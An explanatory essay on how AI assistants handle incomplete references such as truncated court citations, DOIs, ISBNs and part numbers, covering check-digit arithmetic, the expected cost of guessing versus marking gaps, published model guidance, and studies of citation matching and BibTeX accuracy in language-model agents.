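# How AI assistants should handle partial references

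## What a partial reference is and what an assistant can do with one

A reference is a short piece of text that points to one particular thing, such as a journal article, a court decision, a technical standard or a component in a catalogue. A partial reference lacks something a reader would need to identify that thing. The end may have been cut off in a photocopy, or the writer may have left out a year that seemed obvious. People give these fragments to AI assistants and expect help with them. A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, so it can nearly always fill in the missing part with text in the right format, called a completion. Some completions are right, but others produce a fabricated reference, which matches nothing that exists, or a wrong match, which names a real item that the user did not mean.

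A paralegal has an old photocopied brief with the right edge of one page missing, and the last thing on one line is "410 U.S. 1". She explains this to an assistant and asks which case the brief cites. In the citation, 410 is the volume of *United States Reports*, the official series of Supreme Court decisions, and the number after "U.S." is the page on which the decision begins. Excluding the orders and single-justice opinions at the back of the volume, four decisions begin on a page whose number starts with 1: *United States v. Dionisio* on page 1, *United States v. Mara* on page 19, *Roe v. Wade* on page 113 and *Doe v. Bolton* on page 179. Knowing the year would not help, since the Court decided all four on January 22, 1973.

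An assistant could answer just "*Roe v. Wade*", the most famous of the possible cases and a decent guess if the paralegal has offered no other information. But if the brief concerns a grand jury that wanted a recording of someone's voice, the case is almost certainly *Dionisio*, and if the grand jury wanted handwriting, *Mara*. A worse answer would be an invented case name next to "410 U.S. 147", a page in the middle of *Roe*. The assistant could also reply that four cases fit and ask what the brief is about. "410 U.S. 1" is itself a complete citation to *Dionisio*, so only the remark about the photocopy shows that anything might be missing.

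### What each part of an identifier does

An identifier is a string designed to pick out one item. How much a gap interferes with this varies a lot between identifiers, and the gap's position often matters more than its length.

A DOI (digital object identifier), the string that publishers attach to journal articles, consists of a prefix and a suffix separated by a slash. In 10.1038/nature14539, which leads to a 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature*, "10." marks the string as a DOI, 1038 is the number of the registrant (here the journal's publisher), and the registrant chose everything after the slash. Both parts are needed to identify an article, because two registrants may use the same suffix and the prefix only narrows the search to a publisher with an enormous number of articles. A missing character is hardest to notice at the end, since suffixes have no fixed length and 10.1038/nature1453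 does not look broken. Someone who knows that *Nature* used five digits in those years can tell that one is missing, but nothing in the DOI shows which of the ten possible digits it was.

The parts of a US court citation overlap more. In *Roe v. Wade*, 410 U.S. 113 (1973), the volume, series and page show where the decision is printed. When those three are intact, the names and the year are nearly redundant, but they help distinguish short decisions that share a page, and a name that doesn't match the page can reveal a mistyped digit. If the page is missing, the citation could refer to any decision in the volume, and if the volume is missing, the search covers several hundred books. The series matters because some reporters reuse volume numbers. The *Federal Reporter*, which covers the federal appeals courts, has restarted its numbering three times, so a citation that has lost the "2d" or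 "3d" after its "F." can fit a page in more than one book. It also publishes the decisions of many courts, so lawyers add the name of the court to the year in parentheses.

ISO 8601-1:2019 is an international standard for writing dates and times. The letters name the publisher, 8601 the standard, 1 the part and 2019 the edition. Without the part and year, the reference fits five documents, because ISO issued the standard as a single text in 1988, 2000 and 2004 and then as two parts in 2019. Some writers, though, leave the year off on purpose to mean whichever edition is current. If the reference instead loses the last digit of the main number, it becomes ISO 860, a real standard about harmonising terminology, so truncation alone can produce a wrong match without any error by a model.

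Manufacturers make up their own part numbers without a common registry, so the maker's name is part of the identifier. Microchip's ATmega328P-PU is a small processor familiar from hobbyist circuit boards. The "P" after the digits marks a low-power version, and "PU" marks a package with 28 legs that go through holes in the board. The ATmega328P-AU is the same processor in a flat package with 32 contacts, which sits on the surface. A programmer can ignore the suffix because a program written for one runs on the other, but a buyer needs it because the flat package won't fit a board with holes for the other. Leaving out the "P" after the digits can also cause trouble, because the plain ATmega328 has a different identity code and programming software may reject it.

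### Gaps that arithmetic can close, and gaps that need a record or a person

Sometimes the surviving parts of an identifier fully determine the missing one. The 13-digit ISBN, the number on the back of a book, ends in a check digit, which the publisher calculates from the first twelve. Multiply those twelve alternately by 1 and 3 and add up the results; the check digit is whatever brings the total to a multiple of 10. For 978-0-306-40615-? the sum is

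9 + 21 + 8 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 6 + 12 + 0 + 18 + 1 + 15 = 93

and the missing digit must be 7.

The same test can recover a missing digit anywhere in the number if its position is known. In 978-0-306-?0615-7, the known digits contribute 88 and the gap has a weight of 3, so three times the missing digit must end in 2, which makes the digit 4. The method always works for a single gap because multiplying the ten digits by either weight, 1 or 3, gives ten different last digits.

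The checksum cannot recover two missing digits, because one equation cannot determine two unknowns. If the last two digits are gone, leaving 978-0-306-4061-??, any choice for the first of them fixes the second, and ten pairs pass: 02, 19, 26, 33, 40, 57, 64, 71, 88 and 95. The checksum also cannot recover a single missing digit if its position is unknown. If a typist drops the third zero after the 978 and writes 978030646157 with no hyphens, a reader can count twelve digits and see that one is missing, but eight different valid 13-digit numbers beginning with 978 could have produced it.

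A number that passes the test has digits that are consistent with each other, but a publisher may never have used it. If the user miscopied one of the digits they supplied, the arithmetic gives a wrong answer without warning.

A DOI has no check digit. Some publishers include a book's ISBN or a journal's ISSN in the suffix, and those numbers have check digits, but they identify only the book or journal and can't help recover a missing article number. Court citations and ISO numbers have no check digits, and part numbers usually don't either. Without a check digit, an assistant that "works out" a missing part is remembering or guessing it.

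A record outside the model can supply the missing part of a reference. If the user with the broken *Nature* DOI also has the title, a search of the DOI registry will normally return one article and its full DOI. Resolution means establishing in this way which single item a reference points to. The model may also produce the same DOI from parametric memory, which is what it can recall from training without looking anything up, and for a much-cited paper it may well be right. The user sees the same text in both cases, but it can be traced to a record only if it came from the search.

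Look-up can't always identify the source, as the paralegal's question shows. A law library's records will confirm that the four cases in volume 410 exist, but reading the cases won't show which one the brief cited. All four are candidates, meaning real items that fit everything in the fragment, and the fact that would distinguish them is in the brief or the paralegal's memory. A later page of the brief may mention the case again by name, or the court's files may hold an undamaged copy. An assistant with access to either should check there before asking her. If it has neither, it can't identify the case until somebody supplies more information.

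### Six responses and the price of a wrong one

Faced with "410 U.S. 1", an assistant has roughly these choices:

- Complete silently. It returns "*Roe v. Wade*, 410 U.S. 113 (1973)" as though the paralegal had supplied the whole citation.
- Complete and say so. It returns the same citation, and adds that it assumed *Roe* because that is the best known of the cases that fit.
- List the candidates, with a few words on each.
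- Look up, in the rest of the brief, a law database or the court's files.
- Ask, for instance, what the brief is about.
- Leave the gap marked. It writes "410 U.S. 1[rest of page number may be missing: photocopy cut off]". This is an unresolved mark: a visible sign, with its reason, that nobody has established part of the reference. It is a form of abstention, the general term for declining to supply an answer.

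They combine easily. A good answer might look up first, then list what remains and ask one question about it.

A little arithmetic helps in choosing between completing and marking. Say that a right completion is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs 9, and a marked gap scores 0. If the assistant's completion has probability *p* of being right, its expected value is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 9 = 10*p* − 9

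which is above zero only when *p* is above 0.9. With four equally likely candidates *p* is 25%, and completing has an expected value of −6.5. Cutting the field to two, say by learning that the brief concerns a grand jury, raises this only to −4. Even a fairly strong hunch fails the test: at 70% for *Roe* the figure is −2. More generally, if a wrong completion costs *c*, the assistant should complete only when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). Scoring rules that penalise wrong guesses bring the same calculation into the testing and training of models.

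The 9 is only an illustration, and most of the argument depends on it. In a pub quiz, a wrong case name does about as much harm as a right one does good, so the threshold drops to 50%. In a court filing, 9 may be far too low. The harm also depends on how the assistant presents its answer. If it says openly that a page number is a guess, and the user checks it as a result, the harm of an error might fall from 9 to 3, which lowers the threshold to 75%. This warning takes only half a sentence, so it is hard to think of a case where filling a gap silently is better, unless the missing part can be worked out by arithmetic. The warning helps less when somebody pastes the citation into a document without it, but a mark inside the citation showing that the page number is unresolved would be copied too.

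The rule also assumes that the assistant has a usable value of *p*. A model that assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time will do harm even when it follows the rule. The model needs to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

The same scheme covers asking the user, which is most useful when the assistant knows least, provided the user knows more. Let *k* be the burden of a question on the user, in time and annoyance, and *q* the probability that she can answer it. Assume her answers are always correct. In the four-way tie, the alternative is a marked gap worth 0, so asking is worthwhile whenever *q* is greater than *k*. If she has an even chance of knowing, that means any *k* below 0.5. When the assistant is 95% sure of a reference, completing it is already worth 0.5, and an answer would add only another 0.5. With the same even chance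 of an answer, asking is then worthwhile only if *k* is below 0.25.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two of the main developers publish long documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's, *Claude's Constitution*, dates from January 2026 and plays a part in training its Claude models. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. They are equally firm in rejecting "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help.

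In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules. They see more reason for rules when errors are so serious that people must be able to predict and check what the model does, or when its judgment may not be robust enough. References in legal or engineering work come close to meeting both conditions. A wrong page number in a court filing is a serious error, and whether a model can tell remembering from guessing is an open question. So a law firm that told Claude never to write a page number it hasn't looked up would be following the constitution's reasoning about when rules make sense.

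OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and revises it more often. The current version came out on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that models which take more consequential actions must go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive. The rest of the guidance weighs against reading this as permission to fill gaps freely. One of the five values OpenAI used to organize the text is honesty and transparency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about.

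OpenAI's Model Spec gives more concrete guidance on unclear requests. According to a German trade article, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive or when an action is expensive, rather than settle the matter silently. It should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first when the bank details have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), who compares the new version with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that the model should cover all readings of an ambiguous question if it can. He also quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

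Most of this was in place before October. In the previous year's version, OpenAI (2025) listed misunderstanding the task among the main risks, and told the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The clarification about premises matters for partial references that contain an error as well as a gap. If the paralegal wrongly adds that the case is from 1971, the assistant should tell her that nothing fits rather than look for a 1971 case to please her.

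Given "410 U.S. 1", an assistant that followed either document would not answer "*Roe v. Wade*" and stop, but the choice is otherwise open. The guidance doesn't set a level of confidence, and somebody has to judge what counts as "unclear", "expensive" or "genuinely ambiguous". Naming the wrong case to a paralegal probably isn't "expensive" if she is merely curious about an old brief, but it is if she's about to copy the citation into a new one, and she may not have said which. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The bill with changed bank details fits the complaint, since hardly anyone would argue for paying it unasked. "410 U.S. 1" is a harder example because four cases match it equally well and one of them is famous.

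Suppose the assistant has a stored memory that this user works on criminal procedure. That favours *Dionisio* and *Mara*, but it is an inference from a different day's work, so the assistant should put those two first and say why. An instruction from the firm never to guess at citations would override the inference, since, as KIberblick reports, preferences that the model has gathered from context may never outrank an explicit instruction of the same or a higher level.

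As I read the rule and the guidance together, the assistant would need only two sentences: one that names the four cases with their subjects, and one that asks which subject the brief deals with. Listing the candidates is easy when there are four. If there were four hundred, a list would be useless, and the assistant would have to ask its question first.

How far any model behaves like this has to be measured. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge the same about Claude and the constitution.

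### The case against asking too often

An assistant shouldn't ask the user about every partial reference, even though wrong completions do so much harm. The most obvious reason is that the user often doesn't know the answer. The paralegal has only the photocopy, so she can't supply the missing digits. It is better to ask her what the brief is about, because she can answer that. The assistant could also find many missing details itself, and a user who has to supply the publisher of a well-known book or the full title of a standard will reasonably doubt that the assistant is useful.

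Clarifying questions do more harm when there are many of them. A researcher who pastes in forty incomplete references and gets forty questions will start answering without reading, even when one of the questions matters. In unattended work, a single question can stop everything. An agent that pauses at midnight to ask about a part number may still be waiting at nine in the morning, with none of its other jobs done.

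Developers feel this pressure as well. In March 2026 OpenAI promoted GPT-5.4 Thinking as doing what users ask "with less back and forth", and an update to GPT-5.3 Instant as cutting unnecessary caveats. Both are improvements for most requests. But when a reference has several candidates, asking the user may be the only way to get the right answer, and a model that has learned to avoid back and forth may not ask.

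An assistant can avoid much of the conflict by marking gaps without interrupting anyone about them. It can look up whatever has a record, fill in what it can establish, mark the rest with a reason, and carry on. The researcher with forty references then gets a finished list and one message at the end about the six that remain open, which they can answer when it suits them. If the next step depends on the missing part, however, the assistant has to stop and ask. For example, an agent cannot order a processor without specifying the package.

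## Informal citation fragments matched to a computer science bibliography

Researchers often create partial references on purpose, such as when someone drafting a paper types "Devlin paper from 2018" and plans to fix it later. Such a note only ever contained a few clues, whereas a truncated DOI was once a complete identifier, so a bibliography has to supply the rest. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, tested how well an AI agent matches such notes to the right entries. His results let us distinguish finding the wrong paper from finding the right one but garbling its details.

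Szeider sampled 104 papers from DBLP, a free bibliography of computer science with more than 6 million entries. Half dated from 2020 to 2025 and the rest from the decade before. He turned each one into a vague citation. Some kept the author's full name and the year, while others gave little more than a hint of the topic. One was "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and another referred to a 2024 paper by Sun about a hybrid algorithm for AUVs, which are underwater robots. The shortest, "Chaki ieee25", gave only a surname, a year and the name of an engineering society that publishes many journals and conference proceedings.

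Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced, worked through the list three times in each of three set-ups. In the first they had only web search. In the second they could search DBLP through MCP-DBLP, a tool that Szeider built, but they typed out each record themselves in BibTeX, the plain-text format in which many scientists keep their references. In the third they used the same search, and the tool copied the record from DBLP into a file without passing it through the model. Szeider sorted the answers into six categories and averaged the three runs:

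| Outcome | Web search only | DBLP search, model writes the record | DBLP search, direct export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, all core fields correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, but DOI, pages or volume missing, or names abbreviated | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0.0% |
| Right paper, author list cut short | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right paper, wrong values in some fields | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
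| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The first four rows add up to the share of citations for which the agent found the right paper, which was 51% with web search, 84% with DBLP search and 83% with direct export. Among those papers, the agent produced a complete and correct record 55% of the time with web search and 56% of the time when it typed out what it had found in DBLP. So the database helped the agent find many more papers, but only direct export increased the share of complete and correct records among the papers it found.

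The database did change the kind of mistake. With web search, the agent replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, so that "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" became "Manal Abu Hammad", and it made up page numbers that it couldn't find. When it had DBLP's data to copy from, it stopped inventing values and left fields out instead. (Errors in records that a model writes from a title and an author are the subject of the next section.)

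Two features of the test favour the database. All 104 papers came from DBLP, so the DBLP searches could never fail because a paper was absent. In an earlier version of the paper, Szeider (2025) names gaps in DBLP as one cause of the "nothing found" results, which can't be right for this sample. In the later version, Szeider gives vague citations as the only cause. Szeider also took the correct answers from DBLP's records, so a tool that copies those records will score zero in the three rows for faulty fields even if DBLP has a name wrong.

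### Why better search left the wrong matches in place

Even a perfect search for "Chaki ieee25" can only list the papers that fit, as with the paralegal's four cases. But an agent can fix a corrupted page number just by copying the correct one from the database.

Szeider concludes that the wrong matches come from ambiguity rather than the search method, because they stayed between 15% and 19% of citations with every search method. With 104 citations, differences of that size could easily be chance. But the web agent gave no answer for 30% of the citations, so it had fewer chances to be wrong. Of the papers it did name, 27% were wrong, compared with 15% or 16% with DBLP. Better search therefore made each answer more trustworthy, and ambiguity probably accounts for most of the remaining errors.

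The agents also worked without a user. Faced with several candidates, they could guess or skip, and with DBLP they almost always guessed. Under direct export, an average run produced about 16 wrong papers and only one or two blanks. On the illustrative scale from the previous section, where a right completion earns 1, a wrong one costs 9 and a blank scores 0, that comes to

0.827 − 9 × 0.157 = −0.59

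per citation, which is worse than leaving all 104 blank. Direct export breaks even only if a wrong paper costs no more than about 5.3 times what a right one is worth. An agent that held back its doubtful matches could do much better. Suppose it left 30 citations open and these included all 16 wrong ones. It would lose 14 right answers and score 72/104, or 0.69.

Szeider expects that showing the candidates to a user would reduce both wrong matches and blanks, but he didn't measure it. The model is already supposed to ask the user if it is uncertain about an entry, according to Glama's *DBLP Citation Processor Instructions*, a copy of the tool's instructions in an online tool directory. It should add [CHECK] to the text when it has found a paper but isn't sure it is the right one, and write [CITATION NOT FOUND] only after at least three different searches. Both marks show that a citation is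 unresolved, but not why. The experiment's six categories don't account for these marks, so a wrong paper marked [CHECK] would count the same as an unmarked one, even though the mark warns the reader.

The wrong-match rate would probably differ in ordinary use. Szeider sampled papers without regard to how often people cite them. Users ask more often about well-known papers, which a model can guess more easily. Users also know what they were writing about, and the rest of their draft usually shows it.

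### How direct export works

The mechanism keeps the model away from the text of the record. It has five steps:

1. The model picks search terms out of the fragment, such as the author "Vaswani" and the year 2017, and sends them to the tool.
2. The tool returns a list of papers. Each has a key in DBLP, for example conf/nips/VaswaniSPUJGKP17.
3. The model chooses one and immediately sends back its key, together with a short label for use in the manuscript, such as "Vaswani2017". Szeider wants this done straight after each search, because a model that has to recall a key from much earlier in the conversation may garble it.
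4. The tool fetches the record stored under that key, puts in the label and adds the record to a collection. If the key doesn't exist, or DBLP doesn't respond within ten seconds, the tool reports an error and the model can try again or tell the user.
5. When the list is complete, the tool writes the whole collection to a file and tells the model only where the file is.

The model supplies two short strings, and every name, title, page number and DOI comes from DBLP. The librarian Tay (2025) describes a more general version of this design in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. The model writes only an identifier, a program confirms that the identifier belongs to one of the documents the search returned, and a second program replaces it with the full reference.

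MCP-DBLP's check is weaker. In the copy of its code that Glama hosts, the tool tests only whether the key fetches a record, so if the model garbles a key and the result belongs to another paper, the tool accepts it. This could happen because the keys consist largely of authors' names and years. The ordinary search results in that copy list the title, authors, venue and year but not the key, so a model that hadn't also requested the BibTeX would have to work out the key, which would mean completing a partial reference of its own. The current version prints the key beside each result.

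If the model gives two papers the same label, the second record replaces the first, and the manuscript then cites the second paper in both places. The tool's reply mentions the replacement, but the model has to notice this and act on it.

The most important error that direct export can't catch is a valid key for the wrong paper. The worked example on *MCP-DBLP*'s PyPI page seems to contain this error. The sample text cites "(Marques-Silva 2023)", and the tool exports a flawless record of a 2023 article by Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev, so a reader has no reason to suspect a mistake. But the same passage cites another two-author paper by both names, "Darwiche and Ji 2022", so the writer presumably meant something that Marques-Silva wrote alone.

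A newer feature, which PyPI documents for version 2.0.3, would help here by showing where each search word matched, for instance that a surname belongs to the second of three authors. For the exported article, it would show that Marques-Silva is the first of two authors, which a careful model could compare with the fragment. The same version searches a monthly copy of DBLP, because DBLP's website now blocks automated clients. A paper that appeared last week may be missing from that copy while an older one by the same author fits the fragment, so even a single match may be the wrong paper.

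### How citation databases match incomplete references

Citation databases had to match incomplete references long before language models existed. Publishers register their articles' DOIs with the agency Crossref and can also deposit each article's reference list. In *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata*, Guenci, Heibi and colleagues (2025) counted 698 million references without a DOI among the 1.8 billion in Crossref's April 2025 data. OpenCitations, a non-profit that publishes open data on which works cite which, discards these references. The researchers built a tool to recover some of them by searching OpenCitations' own database for the cited works.

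The tool runs a cascade, meaning a series of searches that starts with the most reliable combination of details and moves to weaker ones only if the earlier searches fail:

1. year and DOI
2. DOI and title
3. first author and title
4. year, first author and starting page
5. year, volume and starting page
6. year, first author and volume

A reference without a DOI starts at the third search. Each search only proposes candidates, and a score decides whether to accept one. Guenci and colleagues adapted both the cascade and the score from Visser, van Eck and Waltman (2020), in *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources*, who used them to match records between large databases. The original formula is

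S = 15 × DOI + 7 × first author + 14 × title + 5 × source + 14 × other details

where each term runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one. "Source" is the journal or book, and "other details" covers the year, volume, issue and pages. The title term falls in proportion to the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, so a title of 80 characters with 8 wrong letters still earns 90% of its 14 points. The maximum is 55, and a match needs more than 30.

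Guenci and colleagues dropped the journal name and set the maximum at 48: 15 points for the DOI, up to 14 for the title, 7 for the first author, 8 for the pages, 3 for the volume and 1 for the year. The threshold is 26. One of their sample references gives the author Forkman, the year 2009, volume 11, starting page 297 and the full title of a report on animal welfare measures for cattle. If all these details match a record in the database, the reference scores 14 + 7 + 8 + 3 + 1 = 33, the maximum without a DOI. Without the page number it would score 25, which still passes because the tool lowers the threshold for a best candidate within 10% of it. Without the volume as well, it would score 22 and the tool would reject the match, even though the author, year and exact title all agree. A reference with no title and no DOI can never pass, since the other fields total only 19.

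"Chaki ieee25" would earn at most 8 points, for the surname and the year. The cascade would reject nearly all of Szeider's vague citations, including the four in five that his agents resolved correctly. The agents could use a hint like "paper on computer virus" because a language model can turn it into a sensible search, but nothing in their set-up made them stop when the evidence was weak. An assistant could combine the two by searching with the model and using a fixed rule to decide whether the result is good enough to use without asking. Guenci and colleagues' tool accepts the first candidate that passes the threshold, but another paper may fit equally well, so the rule would need to count the candidates as well as score the best one.

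If a reference fails to match and Crossref also has it as plain text, the tool passes that text to GROBID, a program that splits references into fields such as author, title and year. The tool uses GROBID's output to fill only the empty fields, then tries the match again. If the year is implausible, it tries again without the year.

### How accurate the matching is

Guenci and colleagues tested the tool on the reference lists of about a hundred papers, which contained 3,555 references whose DOIs they knew to be in OpenCitations. From a hand-annotated version of the lists, the tool's recall, or the share of these references it found, was 76% according to the paper's results table, though the text gives 79%. From Crossref's patchier data, its recall was 58% without searching by DOI and 69% with it.

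They also report a precision of 100%, meaning that none of the matches were wrong. The test could hardly have produced another result, because it counted a match as false only if the tool returned one of six DOIs that are absent from OpenCitations' database, the same database the tool searches. A match to the wrong paper would have been left out of the count, or counted as correct if that paper appeared elsewhere in the same reference list. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the tool makes wrong matches, which matter most to a user.

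The paper also multiplies the 58% by the 698 million references to estimate that OpenCitations could gain 404 million links. This estimate is probably too high. The 58% comes from references that have DOIs, and even with DOI searches switched off, a DOI that GROBID found in the text could still add 15 points to a score. References without a DOI can't get those points, and the works they cite are less likely to be in the database.

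Visser and colleagues provide better evidence on wrong matches because they checked by hand. Among 120 records that their procedure had left unmatched, they found eight that it should have matched, six of which had scored between 25 and 30, just under the threshold. They also checked the papers at both ends of 60 citation links on which the databases disagreed, where mistakes should be more common than usual, and found two wrong matches among the 120 papers. But their task was easier than completing a reference, since at least 80% of the matches in each database needed only the year and the DOI.

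A looser matching method finds more references but also makes more wrong matches. Crossref's *reference matching for real this time*, an older test, compared the established method with a search-based replacement. The established method had a precision of 98.95% and a recall of 86.85%, and the replacement had 98.09% and 94.56%. The replacement missed about 5 references in a hundred instead of 13, but the share of wrong matches nearly doubled, from about 1% to 2%. This is a good trade for a database that counts citations. An assistant that can mark a gap has less reason to accept it, because a missed match takes a little of the user's time and a wrong one may go unnoticed.

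### When several records fit

*Evaluation of the citation matching algorithms of CWTS and iFQ in comparison* (Olensky, Schmidt and van Eck, 2015) describes how two research groups, CWTS at Leiden University and iFQ in Berlin, handle references that match several articles. Both start with exact matches and then relax the rules step by step. CWTS, for example, will eventually accept a year that is off by one or a surname that sounds the same. If several articles fit at the same step, CWTS takes the one with the most citations, while iFQ keeps all that fit under the strictest rule that worked. iFQ had not yet put its method into regular use, so it had not needed to choose between them.

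Taking the most cited article is a reasonable bet. If one candidate has 900 citations and the other 100, a garbled reference that fits both will point to the first about nine times in ten, assuming that people garble both equally often. That is just enough to break even when the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times the reward for a right one. With 600 citations against 400, the chance is only 60%, but the rule still picks the more cited article and doesn't record how close the counts were. Applied to "410 U.S. 1", it would presumably return *Roe v. Wade* every time. In statistics over millions of references, such errors mostly cancel out, apart from a bias towards works that are already famous. For a person asking about a single reference, iFQ's approach is better, provided the list is short enough to read.

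Errors don't always average out, even in large databases. In December 2025 Crossref found about 150,000 incorrect citation links to works published by Springer Nature. They are a tiny fraction of the more than 2 billion links that Crossref (2026) reported the following May, but they all affected one publisher. Crossref's *Improving our reference matching strategy to reduce incorrect citation links* traces roughly a quarter of them to data from publishers and the rest to its own automatic matching. The references gave "1" as the first page, although the works they cite have article numbers and no page numbers. The matching rules were so loose that the software treated the "1" as evidence of a match, which it could not have done if the field had been empty.

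## Full bibliographic records written from a title and an author

A title and an author's name are usually enough to identify a paper, so an assistant that has both rarely needs to ask which work the user means. It still has to complete the record with the year, journal or conference, volume, pages and DOI. Szeider's agents completed the record for only a little over half of the papers they had correctly found, unless a tool copied it for them.

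Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, studied the same task on a larger scale. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by newer models, for the BibTeX entries of 931 papers from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Each request gave the paper's title and authors, with "et al." after the first author if there were three or more, but left out the year, venue and DOI, as people do in conversation. Each model answered each request once, with web search switched on.

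The sample contained 393 popular papers, the most cited in their venues from 2010 to 2022, and 347 rarely cited ones, from the bottom quarter of their journal or conference. The other 191 papers were from 2025 and 2026, and most of them appeared after the models' training cutoffs.

The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the records were right in every field. The average record had about eight scored fields. If errors in those fields had been independent, only about 23% of records would have been entirely correct, so the errors must cluster in some records.

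The 50.9% figure comes from lenient scoring of authors and strict scoring of titles. The researchers counted an author list as correct if the first surname matched, and the request had already supplied that name. When they required every surname to match, author accuracy fell from about 91% to 80%. The request also supplied the title, yet only 81% of titles were scored as correct. Most of the others had small differences in wording or formatting that would trouble few readers.

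### Which fields go wrong

The share of correct values, with the three models combined, varied a lot between fields and between groups of papers:

| Field | Popular | Rarely cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Title | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 89.8% | 82.5% | 57.2% |
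| Issue number | 74.1% | 71.5% | 59.3% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| Type of publication | 99.4% | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| All fields | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

The issue number did worst over the whole sample, at 72.0%, followed by the DOI at 75.5% and the pages at 77.5%. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for small research groups, cites the benchmark for the claim that the DOI is consistently the worst field and bases its reference format on that claim. The ranking is slightly off, but prioritizing the DOI is reasonable because a reader can find a paper without its issue number, whereas a wrong DOI leads to another paper or to nothing.

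Most errors were fields left blank (10.1% of all fields). The models got another 3.5% partly right, invented 1.8%, and took 1.0% from another paper or the wrong version. Claude left the most blank (13.8%) and GPT-5 invented the most (2.2%). When a model filled in a field, it was right 93% of the time, just above the 90% needed to break even when errors are penalized ninefold.

A blank field is safer than an invented one, but ambiguous. Some articles have no issue number, so a reader can't tell whether the model left the field out correctly or failed to find the value. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education, doesn't class an incomplete reference as hallucinated if what remains is correct and identifies the work. Rao and Callison-Burch count the blank as an error because the user asked for a full record. Marking the field as unresolved would satisfy both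 standards better than leaving it blank.

Most faulty records still described the right paper. Of the 1,372 records with an error, 895 had only one or two faulty fields. For example, Gemini gave the pages of a well-known conference paper on social networks as 539–547 when they are 548–556. The page count was right, and no reader would notice the error without looking the paper up.

In 14 records, at least three fields came from the wrong source, and the remaining 463 had three or more errors of other kinds. One of the 14 was for a paper by Yamashita, "Impact of relapse site on oncological outcomes after radical nephroureterectomy". The user had supplied the exact title, but GPT-5 returned "Clinical implications of intravesical recurrence after radical nephroureterectomy", a real article with the same first author and year, published in a different journal.

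Rao and Callison-Burch argue that errors in the author, venue and year reveal such substitutions, because these fields tend to fail together. When the venue was wrong, the DOI was wrong 98% of the time. But about 350 records lacked a correct venue, far more than the 14 substitutions, and by their figures roughly 250 of those had no venue at all. Incomplete records therefore explain much more of this pattern than wrong papers do. A user who doesn't yet know the venue would also find it hard to apply their suggested check of author, venue and year. Comparing the returned title with the requested one would have caught the Yamashita error.

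### Memory, search and the drop for recent papers

Rao and Callison-Burch designed the three groups to separate parametric memory from search. A model has probably seen the details of a popular paper many times in training. It is less likely to remember a rarely cited paper, and it can't remember one that appeared after its training. Accuracy fell by 27.7 percentage points from popular to recent papers, whereas the three groups would have scored about the same if search made up for everything missing from memory. The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search.

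But recent papers are also harder to find because search engines and databases take time to index them. In the researchers' data, GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those from 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026. Its stated knowledge ends in October 2024, before any paper in the recent group, so memory can't explain the fall, and Rao and Callison-Burch attribute it to indexing delays. They mention this to show that Claude's later training date did not distort the results, but it also weakens their main inference, because some unknown part of the 27.7 points comes from the delay.

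The differences between models support the same conclusion. Gemini's accuracy fell by only 9.7 points, to 83.4%, while GPT-5's fell by 34.8 and Claude's by 38.7. Gemini's stated knowledge ends in January 2025, so it is unlikely to have memorized the recent papers either. Its search engine must have found better pages, or the model must have used them better. The number of sources doesn't explain the difference, since Gemini typically consulted 8 per record and GPT-5 consulted 50.

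The rarely cited papers allow a fairer comparison, because most of them had been online for years. Their records still scored 10.7 points below those of the popular papers. Memory may explain the gap, but famous papers are also easier to find because thousands of web pages repeat their details. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 papers, 48 of them popular, and got 85.1% of their fields right. So memory can supply most of a record, at least for papers where a model skips the search.

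The companies' search tools don't show whether a model copied a value from a web page or remembered it. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge this, but later say that models commonly find the right page and then rebuild the record from memory. Repeating the test on the popular papers with search off, and on the recent ones with the correct page in the prompt, would settle much of the question.

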